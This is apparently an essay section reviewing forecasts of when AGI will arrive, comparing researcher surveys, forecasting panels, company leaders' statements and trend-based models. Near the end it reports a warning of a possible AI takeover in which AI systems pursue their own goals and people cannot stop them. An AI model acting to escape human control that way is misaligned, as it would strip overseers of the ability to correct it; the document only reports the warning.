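Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions of human-level AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. Respondents to their own survey put it about 27 years ahead, and researchers surveyed in 2016 put it 45 years ahead. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a 2019 survey in which machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks by 2060, or 41 years ahead. By 2023 the forecast had fallen to 24 years, about where it had been a decade earlier under an easier definition. Some of these differences come from who answered and what they were asked to date, but the surveys don't show the expected wait shrinking steadily toward an agreed year.

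### The survey's record on its own milestones

Nobody can yet score the HLMI forecasts, but the survey also asked about narrower tasks, many of which AI has since done. In 2023, Alexander graded the median forecasts for 32 tasks, relying on judges to decide when AI had first done each one.

| Task | Year done | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
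| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Write a good history essay for a high school class | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Give good answers to factual questions with no settled answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |

The 2016 forecasts did well. Of those Alexander could score, six were too early and six too late. All nine tasks that he counted as done came sooner than respondents to the 2022 survey had forecast, and they had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some of the tasks they placed in the future had already been done. A program could write simple Python code in 2021, but researchers surveyed in 2022 expected this in 2025.

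ChatGPT accomplished five of the tasks about three months after the survey closed, although the forecasts for them ranged from four to ten years. Respondents may have read some questions as harder than they were because they assumed nobody would ask about a task AI could already do, but that explanation fits these five tasks poorly. The errors are slightly larger under the survey's definition, which counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried.

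Alexander's explanation is that people choose a number of years from now rather than a calendar date. If they always translate "hard, but not impossible" into about six years, the same habit can look prescient in 2016 and foolish in 2022. The forecasts partly fit this explanation. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, when it should have stayed the same unless researchers had learned something new.

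Some forecasts were too early. In 2016 researchers expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021, but it had done neither when Alexander wrote. He found almost no correlation between the tasks researchers expected AI to do first and those it did first. This limits how much one can infer about AGI. HLMI requires AI to do every task, so its date depends on the last tasks AI learns to do, and early success at essays and code is weak evidence of when machines will be able to wire a house.

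The 2023 respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do 33 of 39 tasks within ten years. One of the six exceptions was solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human help. They expected this about 20 years after AI could write a bestselling novel.

### Who answered, and whether they can forecast

Because 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, those who did might hold unusual views. In the forum discussion of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a critic suggested that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may not have opened the survey. Grace responds to such objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), noting that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because the questions annoyed them. Only 7.6%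 of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive.

The team also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry, women and highly cited authors were all less likely to reply. Most such traits had no clear connection with people's HLMI dates, with the exception of education. People who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than others did, and were somewhat less likely to reply. They made up about four in ten of those who answered the HLMI question, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the overall date roughly a year earlier, a small change compared with the 17-year gap between the two ways of asking. The comparison can't establish what non-respondents think, but any bias would have to be very large to affect the date as much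 as the wording does.

The respondents' lack of forecasting skill is a more serious problem. Knowing how to build a vision system doesn't teach someone to predict the next 30 years of technology. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts in a subject often forecast it badly, but reply that the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. This works when individual errors cancel out, as they roughly did in 2016, but not when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as in 2022. In the *FAQ*, Grace argues more modestly that governments have to act on some guess about AI, and that informed guesses stated openly are better than hidden ones. She recommends treating the figures as rough estimates.

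### Since October 2023

The 2023 answers are more than three years old and predate most of AI's visible progress. AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described its results as "coming soon". In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still used the 2023 wave as the most recent large survey of experts, and its forecast dates appear to be the newest published from any survey of this size.

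In a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). Someone could hold that view and still expect a new approach to succeed within ten years. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. In 2023, only 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, though the two surveys may have worded the question differently.

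A new survey wave would probably give earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had again expected too little progress. But nobody can calculate the new dates from the old ones; researchers moved their HLMI date by only one year between 2016 and 2022, even though OpenAI released its first well-known language models in that period. More recent dates come from smaller, selected groups that answer repeatedly, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose spring 2026 answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

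## Forecasting panels, specialists and AI company leaders

Forecasts made since the 2023 researcher survey come from smaller groups, whose organisers chose members in different ways and asked them about different events. Their median dates for AGI range from the early 2030s to the late 2050s.

The broadest group is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month the Forecasting Research Institute asks the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers for forecasts. It also asks superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term political and economic questions, and members of the public. Metaculus is a website where anyone can post a forecast, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* tracks the dates its users forecast for AGI. The Summit on Existential Security is the Centre for Effective Altruism's small meeting for leaders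 in work on existential risk, and its organisers surveyed attendees in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed national security practitioners for its report *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026).

| Group | When they answered | Event they dated | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 |
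| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | About 40% by 2047 |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | AI passes four tests, one involving robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| 59 Summit attendees | February 2026 | AI could fully automate more than 90% of job roles | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2033 |
| 111 US national security practitioners | April–July 2026 | AI has human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 50% by 2032 |
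| Heads of four AI companies | December 2024–August 2025 | No shared definition | Mostly between 2026 and 2035 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Perhaps within ten years |

### LEAP's dates for AGI

LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists estimated the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it does.

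To meet the question's standard, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's account instead describes the standard as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best person in a field is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, so anyone who had the footnote in mind would probably give a later date.

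Under either wording, a system could qualify even if robots still couldn't patrol a street or repair a power line. Lock-in would also require AI soldiers and police, so an expert who gave LEAP a date of 2050 might give a later date for AGI in the strict sense.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100. If it does, the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. It would be easy to quote 2050 as the experts' median date, but it leaves out the one-in-five chance that the panel never recognises AGI this century. Multiplying the two answers puts that chance back in:

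- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80). That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057 or 2058.

This is an approximation, because the middle answers to the two questions may come from different people. Suppose three experts give AGI a 100%, 80% and 60% chance of arriving this century and, in the same order, a 50%, 90% and 40% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives at all. Multiplying the two middle answers gives 80% × 50% = 40%. But the experts' overall chances for 2050 are 50%, 72% and 24%, with a middle value of 50%. The shortcut would be exact if experts who were surer of AGI always expected it sooner. That is probably true of many panellists, so the late 2050s should be a fair estimate, though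 not precise to the year.

Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047 if it happens, which implies about a 40% chance by that year. Neither group is close to agreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts across the panel's early questions came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from the uncertainty that each expert expressed, which a better-chosen group would not remove.

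The eighth wave also included a question closer to transformative AI, in which panellists placed AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, or about a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture. The figure for AGI by 2039 is only about 20%. That figure comes from medians rather than an average, so the comparison is rough, but the gap suggests that many experts think AI could transform the world before their colleagues would agree to call it AGI.

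The panel had answered the same question in the summer of 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average level rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Nearly three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer after nine months of rapid progress.

### The dispute over LEAP's wording

LEAP decides whether AGI has arrived by a vote of its panel, and an earlier question judged this way caused problems. In LEAP's first wave, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The Forecasting Research Institute then reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

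Panellists had estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for events, rather than giving that probability. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of short AI timelines, pointed out the difference in November 2025 in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Forecasting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

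The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences. Take someone who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and who expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. That person should expect a vote share of

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

and 36% is also the answer that LEAP's scoring rule would reward. Someone else could reach 36% from quite different beliefs, so nobody can work back from the vote share to the probability. Nor is it clear that panellists did this calculation. The question ran to more than three pages, and one superforecaster admitted having answered as though it asked for a simple probability.

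By early December 2025, the Institute had corrected both its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Both now say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the design to titotal, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas a vote gives the Institute a result it can use to score every forecast. Karger also argued that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that it concerned one of 18 questions.

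Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, which might have led panellists to expect more. It included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, which Metaculus forecasters did not expect until 2032. A co-author of the report replied that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Bouchard put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand. That now looks much too low for intellectual work. In the slow scenario AI "rarely" finds new solutions to difficult problems, and by late 2026 it was already doing better than this in mathematics. Bouchard's objection is stronger for household robots.

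The eighth wave's AGI question avoids the worst of this confusion by having panellists estimate the probability that a majority will agree that AGI has arrived. But a majority could recognise AGI years late or declare it too early, so the dates depend partly on what panellists think of one another's judgment.

### LEAP's record so far

Two of the panel's forecasts can already be partly compared with events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers that 277 experts and 58 superforecasters gave between 18 August and 15 September 2025. They estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave 60% by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave at least 81%, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

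Within a year, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that some 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

The event came surprisingly early for something given a 60% chance by 2040, though that doesn't by itself make the forecast wrong. If the chance had been the same in each year until it happened, 60% by the end of 2040 would mean about 6% in the first year, and even a forecast of 81% would mean only about 10%. The panellists presumably expected AI to improve over time, in which case they would have put the first-year chance lower still. The outcome is therefore evidence against the panel's timing, although a single event can't show how far off its other dates are.

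The other comparison uses task time horizons, which measure AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. When the eighth wave opened, the best system could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Less than three weeks into the wave, the longest time horizon had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that experts expected by December, and had passed the public's median forecast.

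Both misses were in the same direction, as were the researchers' misses on narrower tasks in 2022, but they don't show that LEAP's AGI date is also too late. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, two decades before the conditional median for AGI. Experts evidently think that a system able to do a programmer's daily work would still be far from outperforming strong professionals in every office job. If AI can do the software tasks several years early, an expert who holds that view need not bring the AGI date forward by as much. A better test of the AGI date would be whether AI also beats the panel's forecasts in occupations where answers can't be checked automatically.

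### Metaculus and the superforecasters

As of February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020, their median forecast was about 50 years away. But according to 80,000 Hours, both the 25% and 50% dates moved two years later between early 2025 and early 2026.

People choose whether to forecast AGI on Metaculus, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the question attracts those with an unusual interest in AI, who probably expect AGI sooner than other people do. The question's definition of AGI requires general robotic abilities, which makes the date later because robots lag behind other AI. But it does not require AI to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas, which makes the date earlier. A system might therefore pass all four tests and still be unable to do most jobs that people can do remotely. That is a serious gap for lock-in,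 which would need AI officials able to work unsupervised.

Superforecasters have given very different dates. In 2022, 80 of them joined 89 experts in a four-month tournament on existential risks, where participants earned rewards for persuading others as well as for accuracy. Thirty-three superforecasters predicted when AGI, as Metaculus defines it, would arrive, and their median forecast gave it a 25% chance by about 2048. They stopped updating their forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some of their predictions about how much computing power developers would use for training have already proved wrong.

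The following year Samotsvety, a small team with an outstanding forecasting record, gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030. The two groups gave similar probabilities for dates about 18 years apart, although the members of both had proved good at forecasting. Samotsvety's members had studied AI much more closely. They may have learned something the other group missed, or people who already expected AGI soon may have been more willing to study AI. We can't tell from these dates which explanation is right. No one has shown, either, that skill at predicting next year's elections carries over to predicting an unprecedented technology decades ahead.

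LEAP's superforecasters put AGI at about 40% by 2047, while the 2022 group gave 25% by almost the same year. LEAP's definition leaves out robotics, which should make its date somewhat earlier even without a change of opinion. The shift is much smaller than on Metaculus, where the median fell from about 50 years away to seven. In LEAP's first three waves, superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% of the relevant questions and more on only 4%. By spring 2026, their AGI dates were slightly earlier than the experts', and they expected eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years sooner than the experts did.

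### Specialists in AI risk and national security

The Summit asked when AI could fully automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy. This was close to the researcher survey's question about full automation of labour, and it also told respondents to ignore adoption. The median answer for a 50% chance was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The researchers had said 2116 for full automation of every occupation.

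The Summit's question allowed the hardest tenth of roles to remain, and its respondents had seen over two more years of progress. These differences explain part of the 83-year gap, but probably not most of it, since some attendees said that including physical jobs had already made their dates later, by one to three years in one person's estimate.

People who don't expect AGI until the next century have less reason to spend their careers preventing an AI catastrophe, so forecasts from a Summit of people who do this work will lean towards early dates. The organisers also published answers only from attendees who agreed to make them public, 59 in all, which is a further source of selection.

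One critic went further and argued that the organisers invited people partly because they shared one cluster of views, gave them essays by its central figures, and then reported their agreement as the opinion of "leaders and key thinkers". The critic estimated that this cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser conceded that an event about existential risk selects for a certain outlook, but thought the essays had much less influence than the critic supposed, because many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter said this reply missed the point because several other schools of thought also worry about existential risk. An attendee thought about half of the five schools the commenter listed were decently represented.

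The dispute was mostly about the survey's findings on funding and research priorities, and the organiser's reply is more convincing on those than on dates. Reading an essay shortly before a survey may change someone's priorities, but it is less likely to change a date they have considered for years. The choice of whom to invite could still bias the dates, whatever the attendees read.

Of the IST survey's 111 respondents, 87% had worked in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Their median best guess for AGI-like systems was 2032, and 80% expected such systems by 2035. They put superintelligence at 2038, although twenty said AI would never reach it. They were evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical.

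Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe these dates as close to those of professional forecasters, citing a model from the AI Futures Project and a Metaculus question about the first "weakly general" AI, a lower bar than human-level ability in all domains. How close the dates are depends on which forecasters are chosen, since LEAP's superforecasters, who answered in the same spring, gave AGI only about a 40% chance by 2047.

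The IST definition probably explains more of the 25-year gap between the IST respondents and LEAP's experts than doubts that AGI will arrive at all do. Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not arrive this century moves the LEAP median only from 2050 to the late 2050s, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. The IST definition, "human-level knowledge and intelligence", sets no requirement for cost or for outperforming strong professionals in every office job, and some people would say that today's best systems are already close to it.

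Recruitment probably made the dates earlier too. The IST team found respondents through professional networks and asked them to suggest others, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The team acknowledges that its sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important policy issue. Several respondents complained that their colleagues underestimate the pace of AI, so a random sample of officials might well have given later dates. A minority of respondents rejected the question. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence are not "useful constructs to inform policy", and others suspected companies of shaping the definitions to attract investment.

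Metaculus, the Summit and the IST sample all give dates of 2032 or 2033, but their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because all three attract people with a strong interest in AI who are likely to read many of the same forecasts. LEAP chose its experts mainly for their standing in their fields, so expecting early dates had less influence on who was included. Even so, people willing to answer questions about AI every month may expect more from it than their colleagues do.

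### Company leaders and Geoffrey Hinton

The heads of AI companies have given some of the earliest dates. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". In the same month Sam Altman of OpenAI said that developers would probably build AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious in August 2025, expecting something one could reasonably call AGI in five to ten years (2030 to 2035), possibly at the lower end of that range.

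Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. There is no agreed test for this, but the companies did not announce that it had happened. The Metaculus question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* closed with the answer "No". The dates given by Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have not yet passed.

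Company leaders may forecast AGI too early because people who doubt that it is near seldom found companies to build it, and because an early date helps them raise money and recruit staff. But they also see new systems before outsiders do. 80,000 Hours concludes that leaders have been too optimistic but among the most accurate about recent progress, and that AGI will probably arrive later than they say, perhaps by only a few years.

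Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of the AI company leaders' warnings. The Millennium Prize problem is an early test of the two views, and Anthropic was closer to the truth on it. The company told the US government in March 2025 that by 2027 it expected AI with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, which would make a solution in 2026 unsurprising. The median LEAP expert saw a 40% chance that AI would not even substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. Anthropic's better forecast here doesn't mean that AI will soon be better than people at almost everything, because a mathematical proof is far easier to check than a diplomatic strategy.

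Working in the industry does not by itself seem to explain the leaders' dates. LEAP compared its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in pairs across many questions and found statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than chance would produce. But only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at the leading AI companies, so the comparison is weak evidence about the people who have seen unreleased models.

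Some of those people have spoken publicly since. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic joined Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, in warning that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, a process that could make progress much faster. If they are right, a forecast that assumes steady progress could be badly wrong, even if it has been accurate so far.

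At a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that superintelligence was nearer than he had ever believed (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Before a meeting with European leaders in Dublin that week, he said he had been telling people it might come within ten years, and was then frightened to hear the lecturer, Paul Christiano, speak of perhaps the next 18 months. A Danish newspaper article, *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), quotes these remarks from The Telegraph under a headline in which Hinton warns that AI will kill us in three years. Hinton's own figure was ten years, which he gave as a possible timeframe for superintelligence.

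The three-year figure came from Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and has just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He opened the lectures by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". As quoted by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. This implies a substantial chance that extremely capable AI arrives before 2030, but it is not a median date for AGI, because a high risk may still be well below 50%. Hinton's alarm is partly a response to Christiano's argument, so anyone counting expert opinions should not treat the two warnings as independent.

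## Models that derive a date from measured trends

Some forecasters project a measurable quantity forward to estimate when it will reach the level they think AGI needs. Their models have tracked the computing power used to train AI, the length of the tasks AI can complete, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anyone can change an input and see how far the date moves, whereas outsiders can seldom trace the judgements behind panel medians and public warnings.

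### Computing power compared with the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on "biological anchors", the model of training costs behind Karnofsky's dates. The model compares the computation needed to train a transformative AI system with the computation a developer could afford in each future year.

Cotra estimated the requirement from biology. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, then in its first billion seconds, or about 32 years, it performs

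10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

This is a low estimate, because it assumes that training an AI system takes no more computation than a person uses while growing up. A very high estimate, about 10⁴¹ operations, counts all the computation that animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, which assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain and differ in how much training it needs. The model then projects cheaper computing, larger budgets and more efficient algorithms. Its median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

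The weakest assumption is that biology is a useful guide to how much computation AI requires. Suppose affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold every three years. A requirement 1,000 times higher would then delay AI by nine years, and the gap between the lowest and highest estimates corresponds to a delay of about 50 years. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that an engineered system doesn't have to use computation in anything like the way a brain or evolution does, so the comparison can't determine a date.

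In 2022, Cotra moved the median from 2050 to 2040, partly because she now thought AI that could automate AI research would be enough to transform the world. Developers have since passed the lowest estimate of the training computation needed, 10²⁴ operations. By outside estimates, OpenAI used more than ten times that to train GPT-4, which was not AGI. This counts against the low end of the range but doesn't test the higher estimates.

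Few forecasters now base their estimates on the brain, but some still use parts of Cotra's method. Like Cotra, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimates when "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) will reach a required level, but it bases that level on AI's measured performance. Cotra now works at METR, which produces many of these measurements.

### Extrapolating task time horizons

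Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's best-known measure. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave AI systems the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each system succeeds half the time. METR also reports a stricter version, for 80% success. If the time horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

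*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^((*t* − *t*₀)/*d*)

where *H*₀ is the horizon at the starting date *t*₀ and *d* is the doubling time.

The 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours in May 2026. It would have to double 5.75 times to reach a working month (about 167 hours, or 54 times as long) and 9.33 times to reach a working year (2,000 hours).

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | After 23 months (April 2028) | After 37 months (June 2029) |
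| 7 months | After 40 months (September 2029) | After 65 months (October 2031) |

Both rates have some support. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts, and can't keep up that pace once it takes up a large share of their computing budgets.

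At either rate in the table, AI would complete eight-hour tasks by about February 2027. The median LEAP expert predicted 2030, so the panel evidently expected the trend to slow sharply.

However, multiplying task length by the same factor may not always require the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Extrapolating from a doubling time measured while AI was in that easier range would overestimate later progress. The best systems are now well past that range, so this objection is stronger against the older data than against the most recent.

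The doubling time might also shrink. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, AI would reach year-long tasks in about 25 months instead of 37. After 40 months the formula would give an infinite horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that disagreement over this kind of acceleration can produce vastly different dates.

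### Why a long task on a benchmark is not AGI

Forecasters can use time horizons to date AGI only if they know what horizon AGI requires. Lifland and colleagues, who have relied heavily on the measure, say it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough even to replace software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had set the requirement for replacing them at an 80% horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut it to one year because a new Anthropic model had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). If horizons double every four months, the change brings the date forward by only about six months. The larger doubt is whether the tasks used to measure horizons resemble the work that AI would have to take over.

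A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. Developers can use such tasks for reinforcement learning, so AI improves fastest at the work that is easiest to measure. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. But it had improved at design. The newest models were "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

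Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into time horizons. This gave the best AI a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on 1 September. OpenAI's data on research tasks inside the company imply about 12 minutes, and Google's imply about 9 minutes. The index-based figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's, but these ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares each company's figure with the index-based estimate for the same model.

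Even the smaller ratios are too large to ignore, though they probably overstate the difference in ability. If more than a fifth of the tasks that staff hand over were impossible as described, no system could reach 80% success on the whole set. Naam discusses impossible tasks as an objection to his argument. The 26.7-hour figure is also converted from other scores, and it is more than four times what doubling every four months from May would give. I would not extrapolate from it, and the 12-minute figure is no better a measure of what AI can do with a well-described task.

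### When AI speeds up AI research

Unlike the previous two methods, *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, accounts for AI speeding up AI research. In the scenario, AI first automates coding, which speeds up research, which then produces AI that is better at research. This feedback loop leads from full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027.

Whether the feedback leads to an explosion depends on how fast the remaining problems get harder. Suppose each advance in AI doubles the speed of research, and each would have taken a year at the original speed. The first advance takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, so any number of them fits within two years. But if each advance also needs twice as much research as the last, every one still takes a year. The models depend on an assumption about how quickly research speeds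 up compared with how quickly the problems get harder, and this assumption is their weakest point.

The AI Futures Project has moved from time horizons towards *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Its simplest version assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, grows exponentially. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the doubling time of the gain at five months, and the uplift needed for an "Automated Coder" at 20. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

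log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

This gives a date of May 2028. The starting value is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4. A starting value of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and a value of 4 moves it to about September 2027.

The authors' overall forecasts for an Automated Coder, which assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, differ mostly at the late end:

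| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The ranges for superintelligence have been wider still. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's 10% date was 2027 and his 90% date was 2195, a range of 168 years that a headline giving a single year leaves out. Newspapers had just reported that he was delaying his forecast, and the AI Futures Project complained of substantial errors in those articles in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

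The group has also checked the scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later raised that figure to about 75%. Their forecast dates moved earlier through 2026, with an abrupt shift in November.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The cause was a METR investigation inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, until 29 October 2026, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about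 twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, in which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

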